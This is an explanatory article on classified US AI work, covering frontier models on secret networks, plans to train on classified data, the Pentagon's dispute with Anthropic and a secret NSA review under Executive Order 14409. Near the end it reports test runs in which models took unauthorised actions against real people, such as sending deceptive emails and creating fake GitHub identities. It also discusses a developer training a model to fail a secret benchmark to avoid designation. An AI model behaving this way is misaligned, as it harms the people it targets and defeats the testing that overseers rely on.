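# Classified AI research: how likely a secret tier is and how it could be governed

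## What would count as classified AI research?

Classified AI research is work on artificial intelligence whose methods, results or existence a government keeps secret under its national security rules. An informal name for it is "black AI", after the "black projects" of defence research, in which militaries developed aircraft, satellites and weapons without admitting it. Black AI is not an official category, and people often use other names for the same thing. A 2026 forum post, *Dawn of the "national security" tier of AI*, predicted a tier above the consumer and business markets, where any system past a certain level of general intelligence would probably end up, with its makers in de facto partnership with the US government.

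Secret AI work is not new. DSIAC's older article *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes a Pentagon effort to use AI to anticipate the launch of nuclear-capable missiles and to track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. A system like that is built for a specific task and customer. The newer question is whether the same secrecy will extend to frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Private companies build these models, sell access to them and publish at least something about how they behave. If a government made them secret, outsiders would lose the partial view they have now.

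### How US classification works

Congress has legislated on parts of the American system, but presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains. The present rules date from December 2009, when President Barack Obama signed that order. Its text, the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets four conditions that must all hold before an official may classify a piece of information:

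- The official has written authority to classify.
- The government owns the information or controls it, or someone produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls under one of eight headings. They include cryptology, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
- The official has reasonable grounds to expect that disclosure would damage national security, and can describe the damage.

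For AI the second condition is the awkward one, because private companies own nearly all frontier models. (Whether the law gives the government other ways to reach their work is a separate question.)

Information is Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials must also set a date for release, normally ten years ahead and at most 25, with exceptions for material such as the identities of human sources. They may not classify information to hide a crime, spare an agency embarrassment or hold back a competitor, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. The rule on basic research seems to offer frontier AI little protection, because a White House memorandum that the digital rights group EFF criticised in 2024 had already described AI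 as having "significant and growing relevance to national security".

A person needs three things to read a classified document. The first is a clearance, which is an agency's finding that the person is trustworthy. The standard background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* The second is a signed nondisclosure agreement. The third is a "need to know", meaning that someone in the executive branch has decided that the person's job requires that specific information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Russian submarines therefore has no right to open a Top Secret file on Chinese AI.

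A special access programme limits access to a set of classified information more tightly than its classification level normally would. Only the secretaries of state, defence, energy and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, or their principal deputies, can create one, unless the president authorises someone else. Where no statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules will not protect it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) applies the same test to the Pentagon's most sensitive information about advanced systems and technologies, and AI would fit that description as written.

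The Federation of American Scientists (2013), which has long tracked government secrecy, describes how these programmes differ in sensitivity. The government admits that an acknowledged programme exists but keeps its contents secret. The existence of an unacknowledged programme is itself classified. The most sensitive are waived programmes, which are exempt from the normal reports to Congress, so only eight senior members of its defence committees may hear of them. Programmes can also contain compartments and sub-compartments, and someone with access to one may know nothing about another.

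Timber Wind, a nuclear-powered rocket for defence against ballistic missiles, was for a time an unacknowledged programme, which is what "black project" means in its strict sense. People working on it could not reveal its existence even to a Pentagon engineer outside the programme who held a Top Secret clearance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such secrecy seemed to foster mismanagement, and cites the A-12 naval aircraft, a failure that cost billions of dollars. The Pentagon has since made the administration of such programmes more uniform, but according to the group, whether they now succeed more often "is impossible to say".

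The money comes from a black budget, the part of public spending that a government does not itemise. In the United States, the total request for intelligence has been public since 2007. For 2019 it was $81.1 billion, with $59.9 billion for the national programme and $21.2 billion for the military one. The breakdown stays secret apart from leaks, such as the budget summary that The Washington Post obtained from Edward Snowden in 2013. Other states also have black budgets, some of them larger relative to total spending. The Gaidar Institute in Moscow estimated that Russia did not itemise about a fifth of its 2015 federal budget.

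### What there is to hide in an AI system

A model begins as a very large collection of numbers with no useful content. In training, computers run text and other data through the model, measure how far its predictions miss, and adjust the numbers slightly to make the next predictions more accurate. At the frontier, this takes months and an enormous number of specialised chips. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Adaptation, often called fine-tuning, continues training from these weights on a smaller, more specific body of data and costs far less. To run a model, a computer loads the weights and calculates an answer without changing them. An agency with modest hardware can therefore run a frontier model and perhaps adapt one, but training a new one requires computing on an industrial scale.

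The weights are the most obvious thing to protect, since whoever copies them has the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this point in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, describing a finished model as just "a large file on a computer". Alongside the weights, he lists algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs that go into building such a model. These are harder to guard than a file in one respect, because researchers carry them in their heads when they change jobs.

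Training data can be secret too. EFF expects the government to argue that it may need to classify the data behind its AI systems, and that companies must keep the governing algorithms secret under penalty of law. Two provisions of Obama's 2009 order, which long predates frontier models, would support such an argument. Under the first, material that restates classified information or generates it "in new form" keeps the classification of its source. Model weights trained on classified reports seem to fit if they can reproduce the substance of those reports. The second lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals something new. A large set of harmless-looking test results might qualify if together they showed where a model was dangerous.

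Test results and capabilities are also sensitive because a rival can learn from them what is possible and worth funding, even without the weights or the method. For example, a rival might learn that a model can find a flaw in a widely used cipher. Finally, a government would conceal a project's existence if knowledge of it alone might set off a race or a political fight.

### Company secrets and state secrets

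Companies already keep much of the most advanced AI out of public view by their own choice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and that it did not plan to release for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes this as part of a growing pattern in which companies' internal models are considerably more advanced than anything the public can use. The existence of a hidden model is therefore poor evidence of classified AI research, which depends on whether a government is keeping the secret.

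A company's managers decide what to withhold and can reverse that decision at any time. An employee who leaks risks dismissal and a lawsuit, and prosecution if the leak amounts to theft of trade secrets. Outsiders can still learn about the work because courts can order the company to produce documents, regulators can use whatever powers the law gives them, and the company can invite independent testers or publish.

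An official decides whether a state secret stays secret, and the company cannot reverse that decision. The order's sanctions for disclosure range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access, and they also apply to contractors. Criminal statutes can add prison. Only people whom the executive branch has cleared and judges to need the information can see it. The checks on this system are largely inside the government. Someone with authorised access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that monitors the system, has access to special access programmes, but an agency head can bar the rest of the office from the most sensitive ones. Outside safety researchers have no comparable access.

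### Five forms of classified AI work

"Black AI" can mean five kinds of work, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others, so there is no single answer to how likely it is. The five kinds are listed below by how much they remove from public view, starting with the least.

Classified use means running a company's existing model on a secret government network. In May 2025, according to *The classified frontier* (2026), an OpenAI representative hand-carried the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to the classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The questions the laboratory's scientists asked o3 were secret, but the model itself was not, since OpenAI's ordinary customers could use it at the time. Officials sometimes also keep secret whether they are using a model at all. In a Fortune (2024) report on generative AI in the intelligence agencies,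 the CIA's Nand Mulchandani discussed Osiris, a tool that thousands of analysts were using on open data, but would not say whether the agency was doing anything major on its classified networks.

In classified adaptation, the government or a contractor trains a company's model further on secret data. If an intelligence agency did this with its archive of reports, outsiders would still know the original model and its published safety tests, but those tests would no longer describe the agency's version, because further training can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows.

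Classified review is secret government testing of private models, with secret criteria or secret decisions, and it affects the models that everyone else gets. Its official basis is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government networks, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The scheme is voluntary. The America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights* summarises it as government access to a new model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework was ready by its August deadline, but that the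 White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

The secret test's existence is official, but the evidence so far that it works as a secret veto is much weaker. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names neither the models nor the people who described these decisions.

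Classified findings are results of private AI research that a company withholds at a government's request or order. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported this to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They disclosed that the weaknesses exist but withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. VandeHei adds that the administration had asked the leading companies to pause this line of work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did.

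The case is on the border between company secrecy and state secrecy. The companies present the restrictions as their own and mention no classification order in their statement. Who imposed the restrictions matters little to outside cryptographers, who cannot get the methods either way. It matters a great deal to an employee who wants to talk, because breaking a classification order can bring criminal charges that breaking company policy normally would not.

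A secret frontier project would be a government-controlled effort, wholly or partly concealed, to train the most capable models. In the other four forms, a private company has built the original model, and outsiders know at least that the company exists and roughly what its products can do. Here the government would control the weights, the methods and the test results together. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the country could set up and secure such a project and how it could fail, drawing on a year's work and more than 100 interviews with specialists. Such plans are not evidence that anyone has started a project. A president could announce one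 and classify only its methods, as with an acknowledged programme, or could try to keep the whole project black, as the Pentagon once did with Timber Wind. These possibilities need separate estimates, because someone can consistently think the first quite likely and the second far-fetched.

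## Where do secret agencies already use and adapt frontier models?

American nuclear weapons scientists, military commands and intelligence agencies already run commercial frontier models on secret networks, and official announcements confirm most of this. The evidence that anyone has adapted those models on secret data is much weaker, consisting of a reported plan and some disputed contract papers. A private company trained the original model in each case, so the evidence suggests secret versions of commercial products rather than a separate line of frontier research.

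### How OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos

The best-documented case is Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to install an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado. Los Alamos announced at the same time that the supercomputer would move to a classified network.

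Such a network never connects to the public internet, so nobody can open ChatGPT from it or download a model onto it. Someone has to carry the weights in, as OpenAI's representative did with o3 in May 2025. The representative had armed security and brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage from Keating's (2026) Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Once the weights are on the machine, the laboratory's own chips run the model, so a scientist's question never has to leave the network. But every newer model needs another delivery, and chips that can run it.

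Accounts differ on whether Venado was already on a classified network when the briefcases arrived. According to Keating, scientists first used o3 for a wide range of research, and Venado moved to the secure network in August so that they could use o3 for weapons work. *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), published in mid-May, described the move as already under way. Either way, o3 was running on a classified network by 28 August 2025, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced it.

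The laboratory said it would use Venado to study how plutonium ages and to check that guardrails against biological threats work. The acting head of the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories described more routine uses of AI, such as analysing diagnostic data and improving how facilities run. A person Keating interviewed said demand for o3 immediately overwhelmed the system and described being "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". For work like this, the laboratory needed a good general model that scientists could safely give secret material, rather than a model that nobody else had.

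### The Pentagon's classified networks

Most of the agencies' classified AI runs on cloud services, in data centres that companies keep physically separate from their ordinary ones. Anthropic's Claude models became available there early, through a 2024 deal in which the defence software company Palantir provided the secure software and Amazon Web Services provided the cloud (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). Until early 2026, Claude was one of very few language models that the Pentagon had approved for its classified networks.

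The other large developers followed under contracts from July 2025. CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The announcement gave little detail, and much of what outsiders now know comes from a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of the tools now on the classified networks.

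The papers describe more than a software sale. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on military operations and threats. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company's engineers work inside military commands. The government redacted the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight".

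On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced its broadest agreements so far. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Oracle joined a few hours after the others, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Some of the eight are better known for chips or cloud computing than for models, so the list does not mean that eight frontier models are on secret networks.

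The agreements cover Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 networks. Level 6 holds information classified up to Secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is the next level up. According to the official announcement, 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, within five months. That figure doesn't measure classified use. The platform handled only unclassified work when German wrote about it in April.

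So the public knows who signed but has little official information about what the models do. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, July 2026) raised the lack of communication to Congress and the public about how the department uses these tools. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* mentions reports that US forces used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and in the attack on Iran. Claude's maker, Anthropic, may not know much more. When asked whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know, according to The Intercept.

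OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it arranged to see more of how the government uses its models. The company says the models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it controls, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen how people use a model. OpenAI employees with clearances also work alongside the government's users. The company argues that it can therefore check for itself that nobody uses its models to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons or automate high-stakes decisions. It may be right, but an employee who saw a violation on a classified network could not simply publish it.

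### Training on secret data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing a new step, letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Training changes a model's weights, whereas a model that only reads a secret document to answer a question keeps the same weights and does not retain the document afterwards. The report's main source was a US defence official who spoke on background, and the Pentagon did not comment. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* reproduces a long extract.

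Under the plan, the training would take place in a data centre accredited for classified projects, on a copy of the company's model. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that the Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It would then move on to secret data, which could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. But owning the data does not settle who owns the adapted weights, since these would combine the company's work with the Pentagon's secrets.

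The official expected training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks, but it can also undo the need-to-know rule. An agency enforces that rule by controlling who can open each file. Training on a thousand files adjusts one shared set of numbers, so an administrator can't lock the part that came from a single report. Anyone who can question the model may be able to draw out what any of the files contained.

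Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, gave German the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. That analyst should not see reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology, but could ask a model trained on all the agency's files for the real names of its agents in Asia. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised a similar concern about the Pentagon's plan, according to Engadget. Mehta worried that one model serving the whole department would reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance. Mehta was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because the trained versions would stay inside the military.

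The department could avoid this by training a separate version for each compartment. That would multiply the work, and each version would miss the connections between compartments that make training on a large archive attractive. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German the dilemma was a catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much."

The usual alternative is retrieval, in which the secrets stay outside the model. German explains how it works for the Iraq analyst:

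1. The agency puts the documents that the analyst may read into a searchable library of their own.
2. The analyst types a question, and the system searches that library for relevant passages.
3. The system hands the passages and the question to a commercial model on a secure server, which writes an answer.
4. When the session ends, the system can delete the question and the answer.

A question about China returns nothing, because the library holds no files on China and the model never trained on any. Under the earlier definitions, retrieval is classified use because the model does not change. Retrieval keeps the old access rules, but the model can only work with the passages that the search finds.

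It is unclear whether training on classified data has begun. The closest thing to evidence is in OpenAI's contract papers, which The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes. One document requires the company to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It defines mission models as models for national security purposes with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom refuse a request.

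OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that the company rejected the wording about refusals. It also said publicly in February that it was not supplying models with their guardrails off. The Pentagon's account has changed. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours and later said it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft.

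The argument about refusals has drawn attention away from the heading itself, which also appears in OpenAI's February agreement for classified networks. The government redacted all the text beneath it in that agreement. The deal therefore seems to include some work on special national security models. "Refinement" could mean further training on secret data, but it could equally mean training on ordinary data or changing the instructions and filters around a model. Even if it means training on secret data, the Pentagon would get an adapted OpenAI model, and OpenAI would still do the frontier research.

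### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Because the agencies depend on models that companies control, they also have to negotiate with those companies over how the models may be used. The negotiation with Anthropic failed publicly. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. The company refused on 26 February.

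Under an "any lawful use" clause, the customer may do whatever the law permits, and in secret work the government usually interprets the law itself. Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that applied even to legal uses. OpenAI, which signed on 27 February, accepted "all lawful purposes" and added references to particular laws and policies. OpenAI says these references bind the department to today's rules, even if the government later relaxes them. Its contract also bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that this word was "the get out of jail free card".

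On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts reached opposite results, each ruling on a different legal power. On 27 August (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), a judge in California struck down one designation, calling it "illegal and baseless" and "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

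The parallel case in Washington concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. On 25 September, the federal appeals court there ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In principle, the same fear could apply to any supplier that keeps control of its own model, including OpenAI with its safety software.

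The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

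### The National Security Agency's separate deal

The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, so the designation should have ended its use of Claude, but the White House made an exception. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites unnamed current and former officials who said that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic and the government were meanwhile finalising a classified contract to make the access last.

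The terms the officials described are close to those the Pentagon had refused. The contract omits the phrase "any lawful use" and includes a provision to keep the model away from Americans' data. White House officials saw no need for the broader wording at intelligence agencies, because the law already bars the NSA and the CIA from gathering intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad. They hoped other companies would sign similar contracts. How the NSA would apply the data provision is uncertain, because the foreign communications it intercepts can include messages to and from Americans.

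The exception is also indirect evidence that the NSA had no model of its own as good as Mythos. If it had, the White House would have had less reason to overrule the Pentagon during a public fight. The same officials said that a chip shortage had kept the CIA and the NSA from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. In May 2026, these agencies were in some respects behind OpenAI's ordinary customers. That makes a hidden project at either agency seem less likely, but it does not rule one out elsewhere in the government.

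OpenAI had no such arrangement with the NSA. In March, it announced that the department had agreed not to let the NSA and similar agencies use OpenAI's services without a new contract. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained that provision. The officials who spoke in May supported OpenAI's account, saying that its Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA.

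Two later reports suggest that the NSA's access to Anthropic's models was deep but precarious. In early June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a press report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. On 23 June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the agency could no longer use Mythos 5. It remains unclear whether Anthropic and the government ever signed the classified contract.

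## How much secret control does the US government have over private models and findings?

In the deals described so far, the US government is a customer that sometimes doesn't get what it wants. Since June 2026 it has also been setting up a secret test for private models, and it has had a say in what companies publish about some of their discoveries. Its formal powers are weak, because the testing scheme is voluntary and the order behind it disclaims any power to license models. But officials can pressure companies in other ways, and they did so ten days after Trump signed the order.

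### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

The scheme comes from section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Three departments run it: the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency). It has five steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
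2. A developer can ask the government whether a model is over the threshold, even while the model is still under development.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

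The government therefore sees a covered model first, then the partners, then the public. Early access for defenders was already becoming normal in the industry. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* cites OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme as an example of what the order standardises. The order newly gives an intelligence agency the job of designating covered models and the government a say in which partners get early access.

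The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This doesn't rule out a requirement based on another law, because a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue based on the order alone.

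The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The criteria are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether they are too narrow.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, officials met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to discuss the finished framework for these reviews. The companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). One source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room.

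Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. By these accounts, it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said that it doesn't clearly define either state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk. Developers should submit a model as close to launch as possible. A mix of officials, rather than a single agency, reviews it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and employees, apparently including the developer's own, face limits on using it.

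Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. This may spare their makers some trouble, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The strongest Chinese models, from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are also open-weight. These companies would have been very unlikely to volunteer for an NSA test even if the framework covered them.

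Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued to enforce the request, as Allen (2026) announced on 2 September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The suit concerns what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government responded quickly with 132 pages but had redacted nearly everything on them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

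On 15 September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for all of this. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. But on 30 October the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page in full.

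The government did have to give the group an index of what it was withholding, which lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials withheld the document under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another statute keeps confidential, and internal deliberations or legal advice. The first exemption is the most informative, because the order only requires the benchmarking process to be classified, and the government is now claiming that at least part of the framework is classified too.

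### Arguments for and against a secret test

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A cyber benchmark might test whether a model can find a flaw in software and write a working attack. If the tasks were public, a developer could train a model on them, and its score would no longer measure its general skill. A developer that wanted to avoid designation could instead train the model to fail them. Attackers could also study the tasks. Hickok (2026), a critic of the scheme, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

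A columnist for Semafor gives a different defence, that the government has no safety standard to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. In the columnist's view, the scheme's practical use is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive ones, which it would want to keep private anyway. The framework's length gives some support to the claim that there is no standard, since seven pages can't contain much of one. But this defence is awkward for the NSA's role as an examiner, because the agency attacks foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, and so has its own uses for the capabilities it is supposed to judge.

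Critics with opposite aims object to the secrecy. Nolan quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, as saying that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, where people can see and question it. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Developers without clearances may not learn how their own model scored.

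The government may also be starting to withhold the kind of test results it used to publish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, already tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Hickok cites news reports from days after the order that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help future researchers and the wider research community.

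The arguments for secrecy support hiding the test questions and perhaps the pass mark. They are much weaker as reasons to hide who the trusted partners are, how long a review may last or what legal authority the government relies on. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government tester can publish troubling results. In August, Nolan reported the institute's finding that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests the month before. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the result doesn't describe ordinary use, but it would still be useful to a company deciding whether to let such a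 model run unsupervised.

### The June restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government's most forceful known intervention used a different power. On 12 June 2026, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign persons. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in areas such as cyber operations and biology. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, gives the fullest account. Lutnick had reportedly learned that users could get around the models' safeguards. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models.

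Lutnick relied on export controls, the rules that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. According to a reportedly leaked copy of the letter, the ban covered anyone outside the United States and every foreign person inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic responded by cutting off all users, including Americans. On 26 June the Commerce Department let specific trusted partners use both models again, citing progress on safeguards and on the risk of diversion. Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5. The institute says the administration has since lifted the controls on both models, but doesn't say when it did so for Mythos 5.

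SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model rather than to hardware, and describes the legal basis as contested. The controls also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, though its July tests of Mythos 5 suggest it soon had access again. They seem to have reduced even the NSA's access, which part of the US government had fought to keep. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people who connect the agency's partial loss of the model that month to the export restriction.

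None of this was very secret. Anthropic's customers noticed immediately that the models were unavailable, and the reasons soon became public. But the episode showed every developer that the administration could force a released model off the market within days, regardless of what the executive order said about licensing.

### Does the voluntary scheme work as a licence?

A licensing system requires companies to ask permission before acting and lets an official refuse. The order does neither, but companies might still behave as if it did.

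Developers have reasons to submit their models. The government can restrict exports, as it did in June, and it can bar a company from defence work, as the Pentagon did with Claude's developer. It also helps decide which organisations get early access to a covered model, which matters commercially to the developer and its partners. Because the criteria are secret, a developer that doesn't know where the threshold lies can only be sure of staying on good terms with the government by submitting every strong model. That would suit the NSA, whose deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part.

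Six AI companies made further promises on 29 September, when they signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord's name comes from Trump, who has told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The administration's AI task force is also called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, but this is a journalist's inference.

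VandeHei's report that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" would, if confirmed, be the best evidence that the review works as a licence in practice. But "several" might include Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department publicly restricted in June, and a "rejected" model might be one that officials asked a developer to fix before launch, which is the purpose of a voluntary review. No company is publicly known to have released a covered model over the NSA's objection, so outsiders don't know what would happen if one did.

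The scheme probably works like a licence for the few American companies that sell both to the government and abroad, at least when officials object strongly. But it lacks the protections that normally come with a licence. A drug company, for example, can read the rules for approval and challenge a refusal in court. The order says AI companies are free to ignore the secret review, but what happened in June suggests they aren't.

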